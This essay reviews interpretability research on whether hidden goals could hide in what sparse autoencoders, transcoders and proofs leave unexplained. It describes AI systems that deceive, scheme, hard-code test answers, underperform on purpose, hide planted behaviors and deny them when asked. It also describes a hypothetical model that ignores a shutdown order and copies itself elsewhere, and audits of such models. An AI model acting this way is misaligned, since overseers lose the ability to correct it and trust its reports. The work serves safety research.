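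Researchers had earlier disagreed over whether reconstruction error is unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did. Later researchers found that this difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation toward another. This suggests that the error resembles the ordinary variation between activations, to which the model is sensitive, more than arbitrary noise.

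These experiments characterize most of the error but provide little evidence about its rarest contents. Engels and colleagues trained each of their second autoencoders on about 100 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have had about a 10% chance of appearing in that data. Even if it did appear, its effect on the averages would have been negligible.

Researchers can check autoencoders more directly on synthetic data, where they know the true features because they put them there. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the autoencoders they tested this way recovered only 9% of the true features. Synthetic data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the result is a reason not to treat a dictionary as a complete list of what the model represents.

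### Detecting harmful intent

The error can also contain information about concepts that are not rare. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this in 2025 using classifiers meant to detect harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on prompts from other sources, some of which used jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training set.

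The simplest classifier was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Its score was the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

They then trained the same kind of probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. It scored only 0.0018 lower than the original probe on new prompts of the familiar kind, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. If that second figure is on the same scale as the other scores, using the reconstruction raised the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data reduced the gap only to 0.039.

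A test on familiar data would have shown almost no loss of information. Smith and colleagues take the result as a sign that the autoencoder discards information relevant to harmful intent. Alternatively, the reconstruction may still contain enough information, but the probe trained on it may have learned a direction that works less well on unfamiliar prompts.

Probes that used only a few features did worse still. A single feature couldn't separate the training data well. About 20 features could, but that probe was noticeably worse than the ordinary one on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

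They offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some, or it may represent misleading patterns just as well as useful ones. They suspect a mixture of these.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that experiments with a few features don't test whether a dictionary is complete. He argued that even if nothing were missing, a probe restricted to a few features might not generalize better than an ordinary one. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts, and that this was only one of several disappointing results. Marks's objection applies less to the reconstruction probe, which could use every feature at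 once.

Marks also thinks interpretability doesn't need to be exhaustive to be useful. But he accepts that people who saw autoencoders as a step toward the complete list of features that enumerative safety requires probably have "a big update to make".

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at several tasks, including spotting misleading patterns in a dataset. According to a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how well an autoencoder performs on the tasks researchers care about.

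The success of ordinary probes doesn't solve the problem of hidden behavior. Smith and colleagues could train a probe for harmful intent because they knew what to look for and had thousands of labeled examples. An autoencoder is appealing because it might reveal something that nobody has labeled. It did so in a small way in this study by showing that the harmless training prompts included questions and the harmful ones did not. The researchers then removed such differences, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

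### Low error from the wrong mechanism

Even a transcoder with almost no error can compute its outputs differently from the model. It is meant to describe how a layer turns its input into its output, and there may be many ways to do that, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. An autoencoder only has to describe what the activations contain, so accurate, understandable features are enough to make it a valid description.

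Olah built a small example in which the right mechanism is known. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs two neurons per number, one active when the number is positive and one when it is negative. When he trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features.

He then repeated one input so that it made up 5% of the data. Its first three numbers are 1 and the rest are 0. The network treats the three numbers separately and has no special response to this input. But the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects the whole input and produces the whole output. The features for the three numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on this input.

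This happens because training favors using few features. The correct mechanism needs three active features for the repeated input, while the memorized one needs only one and so has a lower sparsity penalty. Olah found that whether memorized features form depends on the product of how often the input repeats and how strongly training favors sparsity.

The difference shows when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature's strength is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2, and the feature adds this strength to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input it gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If the first number falls to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1, 1, but the feature alone gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9.

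On the repeated input, the error node would be close to zero and the attribution graph would look complete, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had memorized that input. More worryingly, a transcoder with the wrong mechanism may behave differently from the model on unfamiliar inputs, where researchers most need to rely on it.

Olah notes that a transcoder can't replace a long computation with an unrelated one, because researchers train each one to match the model's real activations after a single step. Two sorting algorithms that had to match at every step would probably be the same algorithm. His example shows that a mismatch can still occur within one step.

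He also tried a remedy based on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the true network, changing the first number affects only the first output, but with the memorized feature it affects all three. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which he estimated with little computation by comparing them along random directions. The memorized feature disappeared, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

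He calls these results very preliminary and sees problems with applying the method to real models. A transcoder might learn to match the Jacobian artificially, using barely active features with large weights. A perfect match may not be desirable, because real networks spread each feature over several neurons that also serve other features, which blurs the Jacobian. The penalty also compares the Jacobians only at the training inputs, so it doesn't directly check how the transcoder would respond to a trigger that isn't among them.

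## Whether a hidden goal could sit in the remainder

Researchers have found structure in the remainder, including a working mechanism missing from a well-known circuit, but no sign that any of it serves a hidden goal. Whether one could be there is still mostly a matter of argument. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from audits, in which one group plants a concerning behavior in a model and another group tries to find it.

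### An assistant with one exception

Suppose an extremely capable AI system has aims that its developers would reject, but it acts as a helpful assistant except when it could take over the world. The account "this system behaves as a helpful assistant" would then match the system and recover 100% of the loss on every input that researchers are likely to test. Relying on that account would still be dangerous.

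The researcher who proposed this thought experiment first concluded that the percentage of loss recovered is a bad measure of an explanation. After objections, he claimed only that a high percentage isn't enough for a guarantee.

One objection was that "behaves as a helpful assistant" isn't a mechanistic account, since it describes what the system does but not how. A circuit for this system should include whatever part computes whether the system can take over, and researchers who found that part would not need to see it operate.

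Another argument was that it would be very hard to produce a verified account of 99.9% of the loss without noticing the deception. In the usual stories about deceptive AI, the system reasons about its situation on a fairly large share of inputs, so an account that complete would have to describe much of this reasoning. Supporters of this view accept that the last 0.1% could still be the part that matters, and that a behavior might get into the network by some route other than ordinary training. A person could plant it, or the system could influence its own training to protect its aims (gradient hacking).

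This objection holds only if leaving out the deceptive reasoning would raise the loss, and it might not, even if the reasoning runs constantly. Suppose the system checks at every token whether it could take over, and on ordinary text the answer is always no. The check then never changes what the system writes, so an account without it predicts the text just as well.

Ablation might not expose the check either. If the check's output is the same on every ordinary input, mean ablation and resampling both replace it with an identical value. A sparse autoencoder could absorb that output into the constant it adds to every reconstruction. The check would be easier to find if its output varied, for example because the system tracked how close each situation came to an opportunity. An autoencoder could then learn a feature for the output even if it had no effect on the loss, which is a reason to examine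 activations as well as loss.

The objection is stronger if the hidden aim drives the system's ordinary competence. To avoid suspicion, the system might work out what a helpful assistant would do and then do it. It would perform badly almost everywhere without this reasoning, so an account that left the reasoning out couldn't reach 99.9%. But an honest assistant also has to work out what a helpful assistant would do, so an account could describe that computation correctly and still omit the aim behind it.

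### Hidden machinery or a hidden condition

People in this debate tend to conflate the two possibilities raised at the start. An account could miss the mechanisms that pursue a goal, or it could miss only a small condition that redirects mechanisms the system also uses for ordinary tasks.

The frequency-times-cost inequality gives very different limits for the two cases. The table uses illustrative costs and the same 5-nat gap between the baseline and the full model as before.

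| What the account leaves out | Tokens on which this changes the prediction | Cost on those tokens | Loss recovered needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery that helps with ordinary work | 1 in 10 | 0.5 nats | more than 99% |
| A constant check that almost never affects the output | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 nats | more than 99.9998% |
| A rare condition that redirects ordinary machinery | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 nats | more than 99.9998% |
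| The same condition, absent from the evaluation text | none | none | no percentage is enough |

An account that recovers 99.9% of the loss leaves 0.005 nats per token unexplained. It could omit machinery that matters on a tenth of all tokens only if the omission raised the loss by less than 0.05 nats on each of them, which is about a 5% drop in the probability of the right token. The same 0.005 nats could also come from omitting 500 separate behaviors, each of which occurs on one token in a million and adds 10 nats of loss there when omitted.

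The condition for acting on a hidden goal can also take up little of the network. Detecting an exact phrase might need just a few neurons. Recognizing that the operators can no longer intervene is much harder, but a capable assistant needs to understand its situation for ordinary work, so the condition could reuse that understanding and add little. The mechanism that Zhang and colleagues restored to the name circuit is a mild example of such reuse, since it worked mostly by steering heads already in the circuit.

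Researchers may miss a condition in a part of the network they consider explained, rather than in the part they list as unexplained. Suppose they describe a component as planning steps toward whatever the user has asked for, and the description is accurate on every input they test. If a rare signal makes the component plan toward something else, the description is wrong because it omits that signal.

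The inequality therefore supports the view that a nearly complete account would expose hidden machinery, as long as the machinery is useful on ordinary inputs. It gives almost no protection against a hidden condition, and it can't show how likely a network is to acquire one.

### Whether something large could be missing by accident

In 2020, AI safety researchers discussed a similar worry about circuits. They imagined an interpretability method that becomes very good at explaining 95% of a network's weights, while the other 5% contain something important. Their example was a learned optimizer, a part of the network that searches for the actions that best achieve its own objective.

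One participant argued that something as large as an optimizer could hide in the last 5% only through adversarial obfuscation, such as gradient hacking. He called this a hypothesis, but thought it quite unlikely that training would obscure an optimizer by chance.

A hidden goal could plausibly sit in the unexplained remainder, particularly if it occupies few components. As a rough calculation, suppose researchers explain a randomly chosen 95% of a network's components. If a hidden optimizer spans ten components, any one of which would reveal it, the chance that all ten fall in the unexplained 5% is about one in ten trillion. If the hidden part is a condition that occupies one component, the chance is 5%. In practice, researchers tend to start with the components that most affect ordinary performance, which makes a rarely used component much more likely to be left over. In the debate published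 by Greenblatt and colleagues, Greenblatt similarly said that the odds depend on how researchers sampled the components and on what fraction of them would reveal scheming, meaning deliberate deception in pursuit of a hidden aim.

Another participant in the 2020 discussion doubted that obfuscation needs an adversary. Networks often rely on patterns that predict well but make no sense to people, so important computations might be hard to untangle by default. He imagined a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence one step at a time) following a simple set of rules in a form nobody can easily read.

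The subtraction network that Furuta and colleagues studied was partly like this, but removing the part they couldn't describe raised its loss enormously. Such an accident can make machinery hard to understand, but researchers can still notice the machinery if the network uses it on the inputs they test. A hidden condition can go unnoticed without any obfuscation, because it does nothing on those inputs.

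*Lurking in the Noise*, an essay about interpretability, argues the opposite of the 2020 comment through a story about a biologist. The biologist has a good model of how a dangerous bacterium makes proteins from RNA. It explains about 90% of the variation in how much protein each RNA molecule yields, and the rest looks like noise. None of the bacterium's known proteins work above 40 °C, so the biologist sterilizes everything at that temperature. However, one RNA molecule has a folded structure that opens in the heat, which lets the bacterium make protective proteins. The bacterium survives, and the biologist dies. This kind of folding also caused the unexplained 10%.

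The essay argues that evolution shaped the whole bacterium, including the part the biologist's model treated as noise, and that training does the same to a neural network. For instance, when a network packs eight features into three dimensions, the features overlap, so using one slightly activates others. The features can be arranged in many ways, and according to the essay, training should lead to an arrangement in which the overlap is useful.

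*Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, offers some support for this. It reports that features don't share space randomly in large language models. The same odd combinations appear in models with different architectures and training, and they systematically affect what the models do. *A tale of three theories* (2026), however, argues that some noise is irreducible because conflicting pressures inside a network leave fluctuations, even with highly structured data and unlimited training.

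Even if training shaped the whole remainder, it need not have shaped it to serve a hidden goal. A commenter on *Lurking in the Noise* pointed out that pathogenic bacteria aren't optimized to kill people, since they need their hosts to spread. Most of a language model's training rewards better predictions, and later stages reward answers its developers prefer, so a structured remainder probably exists because it helps with those things. It would serve a hidden goal only if some part of training had favored the goal, or if the system had already acquired the goal and was influencing its own training. Heat-resistant bacteria also descend from ancestors that survived heat, but training can't have directly selected a network's response to a trigger that never appeared in it. The network could still respond to such a trigger through the way it generalizes.

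The two arguments, neither of which rests on an experiment, also lead to different advice about training. The 2020 commenter wanted researchers to use what they understand of a network during training to steer it away from becoming deceptive, so that it would never have a reason to hide anything. He accepted that training might instead teach the network to get around the tools, but expected this to be easier to deal with than a system that was actively hiding. *Lurking in the Noise* rejects such training because it would push dangerous behavior into whatever part the tools can't read.

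A behavior that someone plants and conceals is much harder to find than one that arises by accident in training. Theoretical results based on cryptography show that in some settings no practical inspection could find a planted behavior.

### Audits of planted goals

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it, and three succeeded. Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that one team with access to a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York finished before its members on the Pacific coast started work.

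A later exercise that year used models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Auditors with only black-box access, who could send prompts and read outputs but not look inside the models, couldn't reliably tell which models were underperforming on purpose.

Human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could run many more trials. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. The behaviors included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, skepticism about laws that regulate AI, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

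They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the planted behavior and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models admitted to the behavior when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method used only examples of not admitting it, while the other, which worked better, also penalized admissions.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model and could use one extra tool at a time. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

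Five of the tools read or changed the model's activations. They included a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Their average benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Success with internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
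| Conversations | Good examples only | About 34% either way |
| Documents | Confessions penalized | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Confessions penalized | 3.8 points lower |

The three best tools had a second language model write many varied inputs, ran the audited model on all of them and gave the auditor the results, without examining the model's internals. With the best of the three, the auditor succeeded in 58.0% of runs. No tool helped much on the models hardest to audit, which were trained on conversations and penalized for confessing.

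The autoencoder did help in some cases. For the models that learned skepticism about AI regulation from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the auditor found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder added. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the auditor asked questions about them. With the activation oracle, the auditor found the behavior in 14 runs, and with each of two tools that generate many inputs, it did so in 15.

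In another case, the auditor missed a useful clue in the explained part. The behavior was to write programs that hard-code the answers to a programming problem's tests and present them as real solutions. The autoencoder had directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a behavior was missing from the autoencoder's features.

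The clearest example of a hidden condition was the model that praised only Anthropic researchers. None of the internal tools helped find it. The autoencoder and the activation oracle both read activations from a fixed set of 50 general-purpose prompts, and if none of those came from an Anthropic researcher, nothing would have triggered the favoritism. The auditor found it with a black-box tool in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the model had learned the behavior. The tool made the model write the user's side, and the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

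Tools that use a model's internals can also mislead an auditor. One such tool was supposed to make the model more honest by adding a direction to its activations. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on them. The auditor succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with this tool.

### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

Planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations. Researchers have found traces of the fine-tuning data in a model's activations on the first few words of unrelated text, by comparing them with its activations before fine-tuning. A behavior with a rare trigger can therefore leave signs on inputs that don't contain the trigger. A goal that develops gradually through ordinary training might leave no concentrated trace, and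 researchers would have no earlier copy of the model that lacked only the goal to compare it with. Sheshadri and colleagues list narrow fine-tuning as a limitation of their models.

Planted goals could also be harder to find than real ones. The debate published by Greenblatt and colleagues describes how a test could err in either direction. If the team that builds the test model can use only simple methods, such as training on examples, its model may be much easier to interpret than a real deceptive one. If the team can use any method, it can optimize the model to defeat the interpretability tools, and might defeat tools that would have caught a real case. It's hard to see how to make a test that is neither too easy nor too hard.

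Sheshadri and colleagues found that the same tools helped on one kind of model with planted behavior and hurt on another. They say they don't know which kind best resembles future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

These audits also differ from real use because all 56 models had a planted behavior, and the auditor's instructions were to find it. The success rates show how often a tool helps find a behavior known to be there. They don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report a planted behavior in a model that has none, or how strongly a failed search suggests that a model has no hidden behavior.

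### Finding a goal and ruling one out

Confirming that a bad mechanism exists is much easier than showing that none does. If researchers suspect that a component responds to some trigger, they can put the trigger in a prompt and see what the model does. The result is convincing even if their account of the rest of the network is poor. Greenblatt thought that interpretability, if it succeeded, could provide extremely good inputs for getting a deceptive model to reveal its deception, though other methods that use a model's internals might also provide them.

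He expected much less from it as evidence that a model isn't scheming. Even if the research went well, he thought the evidence was unlikely to lower the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would take a starting probability of 50% down to about 9%.

Part of his reason was that the unexplained components could contain the scheming. But he also doubted that a complete account would settle the matter. Even if researchers translated a whole network into a huge program in which every variable had a clear meaning and roughly the expected effect, they might understand each piece and still not foresee how the pieces would interact.

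A model that carries out long tasks could have one part that favors actions that keep a task going, another that discounts instructions from unverified senders, and a third that backs up important files. Each part is sensible and easy to explain. If an unverified message ordered a shutdown, the three together might lead the model to ignore it and copy itself to another machine, although no part of the program represents an aim to survive. Greenblatt made an exception for a program with a very clean internal organization, but considered that very unlikely. Such failures don't depend on the residual, which could be zero.

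Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that many of AI's risks come from developers not understanding how these systems work inside, and would be much easier to address if they did. Some people go further and argue that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, because a clever deceptive system could say whatever its developers wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

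Nanda once held this view and rejected it in 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers will never be able to trust a system on the grounds that "there's not enough things I don't understand left to contain the deception". He compared such a guarantee to promising that a particular person will never betray you, and doubted that any other method could provide one either. He still expected interpretability to help monitor models and investigate strange behavior, as one safeguard among several.

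His reasons were that the tools miss things, that researchers have no record of the true mechanism to check them against, and that networks seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside some clean structure. He guessed that important abilities, including deception, lie in the clean part, but he wasn't sure. He also said that nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%.

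Some readers thought this standard was too strict. One argued that a capable AI system close to sharing its developers' aims will either help them correct the remaining differences or hide those differences and pass them on to its successors. On this view, researchers need only tell whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, which takes far less than a full list of the model's features. But this assumes that a deceptive system shows detectable signs of deception on ordinary inputs. A system that behaved normally until a rare condition occurred might look the same as an honest one.

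Others pointed to the limit that Santos-Grueiro formalized, and argued that internal evidence is necessary when a safe model and a dangerous one would pass the same tests. Another reader noted that companies train their products to sound friendly much more heavily than researchers train their planted models. Outputs may therefore be less trustworthy in real systems than in audits, and internals relatively more trustworthy. Nanda agreed in principle, and said he had tried to suggest black-box methods that could work despite such training.

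In one exchange about the long tail, a reader argued that if 99.9% of a model were understood, developers could run only the understood part. Another researcher replied that existing explanations covered something like 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of networks they tried to explain. Nanda worried that even a 99.9% complete account would be an enormous collection of special cases, and he couldn't predict what would emerge when many pieces that made sense individually worked together.

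*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the approach that Nanda and others have since favored, which measures progress by how well methods do on safety-relevant practice tasks. It argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the network or to improving the measured result. Practice tasks are also limited, like any test set, to behavior researchers already know about.

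## Proving worst-case bounds over the unexplained part

Unlike the audits and loss measurements described so far, a mathematical proof doesn't depend on somebody running the network on the right input. If researchers can prove from a network's weights that its output must stay within certain limits, those limits hold for every input, including ones with a trigger nobody has thought of.

A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test because a network builds its outputs from a much smaller number of parts. Suppose a program looks up one number in each of two 1,000-entry tables and adds them. It has a million possible inputs, but its output can't be lower than the sum of the two tables' smallest entries, and finding those takes only 2,000 lookups. If the program never receives an input that combines those two entries, the bound is lower than it needs to be but still correct.

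### Turning an account into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to small transformers they had reverse-engineered. Each proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true average score. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on that network's average score.

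A program that always returns zero would meet this requirement but would be useless. A program that runs the network on every possible input returns the exact score, but takes far too long for all but the smallest tasks. The researchers used their account of the network to write programs between these extremes, which work roughly as follows:

1. Write the network's output as a sum of terms.
2. Sort the possible inputs into groups that the account treats alike.
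3. Compute the effect of the terms that the account explains on each group.
4. For every other term, find the most harmful value it could take in that group.
5. Count a group as correct only if the network would still give the right answer with all of those harmful values at once.

The fourth step is a pessimal ablation. Unlike mean ablation or resampling, it allows for the possibility that the unexplained part takes a rare harmful value on every input, even if no real input produces that value.

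A mistake in the account can't make the guarantee false, because the argument holds for any weights. If the researchers overlook a mechanism, its effects fall within a term they set to its worst value, so the guaranteed score is lower. Causal scrubbing lacks this protection, since a wrong hypothesis can recover 100% of the loss when its errors cancel.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, and each network trained on fewer than 2.5% of them. On average, the networks get 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

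Each network has one attention head, no MLPs and 8,320 weights. The head attends more to larger numbers, and each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The head then copies the number it attends to, which raises that number's score about 22 points above the others. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 8,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

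This account leaves out three small terms. A number's position in the sequence affects how much attention it gets and what the head copies. The last number also affects the output directly, bypassing the head.

Running a network on every sequence takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. To reduce this number, Gross and colleagues started from the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions, so it is never worse than the worst of the four. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the head ignores the largest number and the network is always wrong. They therefore proved a more precise result that accounts for how the head can actually divide its attention.

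In the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20, the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. Simpler versions of this sequence keep both and fill the remaining places using at most one other number from the sequence, such as 10, 10, 50, 20 or 30, 30, 50, 20. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network outputs 50 on all the simpler versions, it must also output 50 on the original.

The program then needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. The count of these combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so the researchers call this the cubic proof. For each combination, the program assumes the numbers come in the order that is worst for the network.

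The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31% across the 151 networks, which leaves about 787,000 sequences per network uncertified. Each network fails on only about 13,000 of these on average, so about 98% of the uncertified sequences are ones the network gets right.

On a certified sequence, no hidden mechanism can change the network's answer, however rare its trigger. Any hidden exception must be among the other 787,000 sequences, and because the task is small, researchers could run the network on all of them. That isn't possible for longer inputs. The team also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on this task in under two minutes, while checking every sequence would have taken about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training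 GPT-3. But the 11.6% of sequences without a guarantee number about 10³⁵, which is too many to check, and they could include a rare exception.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

To shorten the proof further, the program has to check pairs of numbers instead of combinations of three, and use the worst case for whatever it leaves out. For example, the direct effect of the last number depends on what that number is, but a shorter program finds the most harmful direct effect any last number could have and applies it to every sequence.

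Adding the worst cases of two terms can give a very loose bound when both terms depend on the same thing. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms. When the largest number is 40, the first term is 10 and the second is between −11 and −9. When it is 50, the first is −10 and the second is between 9 and 11. The sum is never below −1, but a program that finds each term's worst case separately must allow for −10 + (−11) = −21.

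The researchers avoid this by moving the average of the second term into the first before taking the worst case. In the example, the combined term is then always 0, the leftover variation is at most 1 in either direction, and the limit is −1. In the real proofs, this trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without noticeably more computation. It works because the researchers know, from studying the mechanism, which terms vary with which numbers.

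They tried 102 proof strategies in all. The table gives results for six of them, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Sequences without a guarantee | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 13,000 (all real errors) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 787,000 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 5.0 million | 2¹³ |
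| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 10.9 million | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention, crude error bound | 2²² | 28.4% | 12.0 million | 2¹² |
| Simplified direct effect, crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | All but about 57 | 2¹³ |

In the last two rows, the researchers replaced a table of numbers inside the network with a simple pattern and allowed for the largest error the difference could cause. The final row is the most extreme case. The last number's direct effect on the scores is typically about 2.5 points, compared with the 22-point advantage from copying, and hardly matters to the network's accuracy. A proof that simplified this effect guaranteed 63.3% accuracy with a better bound on the difference, but with a cruder bound it guaranteed the right answer on only about 57 of 16.8 million sequences.

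### Error with no known structure

Worst-case bounds are hard to prove when parts of the network have no discernible pattern. Gross and colleagues call these parts structureless errors or noise. Noise matters little in an ordinary test because its effects mostly cancel, but researchers can rely on that cancellation in a proof only if they can explain why it must happen.

Setting the effect of position on attention to zero changed accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the networks do just as well without it. But the guarantee has to cover the network with position effects included. The head scores 50 only about 1.24 points above 49 before it converts these scores into shares of attention, and the position effect is about 0.31 points on average. If position raised the score of the 49 by that much and lowered the score of the 50 by the same amount, it would halve the lead. The cubic proof allows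 for the least favorable order on every combination it checks.

These allowances multiply when several parts of the network act in sequence. Suppose each of six stages usually keeps an error about the same size but could make it ten times larger in the worst case. Unless researchers can rule that out, they have to allow for a final error a million times larger than the original.

Something similar happened in the attention head, which computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices (tables of weights) together. The product is very close to one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so replacing the product with it loses little. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst way the errors could combine, their limit on the total error was orders of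 magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out in full would avoid this, but would require the computation they were trying to save.

They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, even excellent researchers would get weak guarantees for large networks. As one alternative, they suggest estimating typical behavior without a proof.

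Structureless error is also a problem for anyone trying to rule out rare behavior. The proof allows for harmless noise and a hidden mechanism in the same way, so no one can tell from the guaranteed score which is present. Only 0.08 points of the cubic proof's 4.69-point shortfall are real errors, and researchers know this only because they could also check every sequence.

### Counting what an account leaves unexplained

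The last column of the table shows unexplained dimensionality, the number of values still needed to describe the network's behavior completely if the account's claims about its structure are right. Checking every sequence uses no account, so all of the network's output counts as unexplained. The network gives 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, which makes the unexplained dimensionality about a billion, or 2³⁰.

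The cubic proof relies on the output being a sum of separate terms, so the program can compute the result for any sequence from five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, or about 2¹⁴. In the proof with simplified attention, the researchers also claim that the main attention table follows one simple pattern, which reduces the number of entries to about 2¹².

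Unlike a percentage of loss recovered, this measure doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. It also doesn't count weights. The network's 8,320 weights determine all of its billion output scores, but someone who had no account of how the weights work would have to treat each score as a separate fact.

An inaccurate account can still have a low count of unexplained dimensions, because the count is calculated as if the account's claims were true. For example, a false claim that the whole network follows a simple rule would leave very few unexplained dimensions. The error would show up in the guaranteed accuracy, so the two figures have to be read together. In some of the shorter proofs, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that a more faithful account gives a better bound for a proof of the same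 length.

Across different kinds of proof, however, proofs that rely on more understanding give weaker guarantees. The researchers see this as a normal drawback of compression, since a shorter description usually loses some detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are a promising way to judge explanations, because they reflect many of the qualities that make an explanation good. Jaburi had contributed the text of one of the proofs.

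### What would limit a proof about a larger model

A proof needs an exact definition of success. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for whether a language model is undermining its operators. Gross and colleagues say their method works for any score that researchers can define formally. They could extend the longer proofs from accuracy to loss with little work, and the shorter ones with somewhat more. A guarantee about average loss would still not rule out a rare behavior if its frequency times the loss it adds were smaller than the slack in the bound.

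The guaranteed score of 95.31% also assumes that all sequences are equally likely. Because the program works through the inputs group by group, researchers can recalculate the score for any other mix. If real use consisted only of sequences from groups without a guarantee, the score would fall to zero. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The researchers expect existing methods to close this small gap but have not done so.

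Computation may not be the main obstacle to extending the cubic proof to larger models. The number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary and the square of the input length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and inputs of 1,000 tokens, this is around 10²⁰ operations, ignoring constant factors, compared with roughly 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3. But the proof works only because the network has one attention layer and retrieves one of its inputs. A language model has many layers and does many things, and unexplained errors can build up further with every additional layer. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale. They argue that much of the difficulty is the general problem of understanding large networks well enough.

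### Guarantees around particular inputs

Another way to get a guarantee is to restrict the inputs it covers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) searches for circuits in image-recognition networks and proves that each circuit stays close to its network throughout a region around chosen images. Earlier circuit searches checked agreement only on individual images.

They call a circuit input-robust if, for every point z in the region,

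‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

The left side is the distance between the two sets of output scores, and δ is the largest distance the researchers will accept. The region contains every input within a distance ε of any chosen image, such as every image that differs from one of them by at most ε in each pixel. The parts outside the circuit stay fixed at chosen values.

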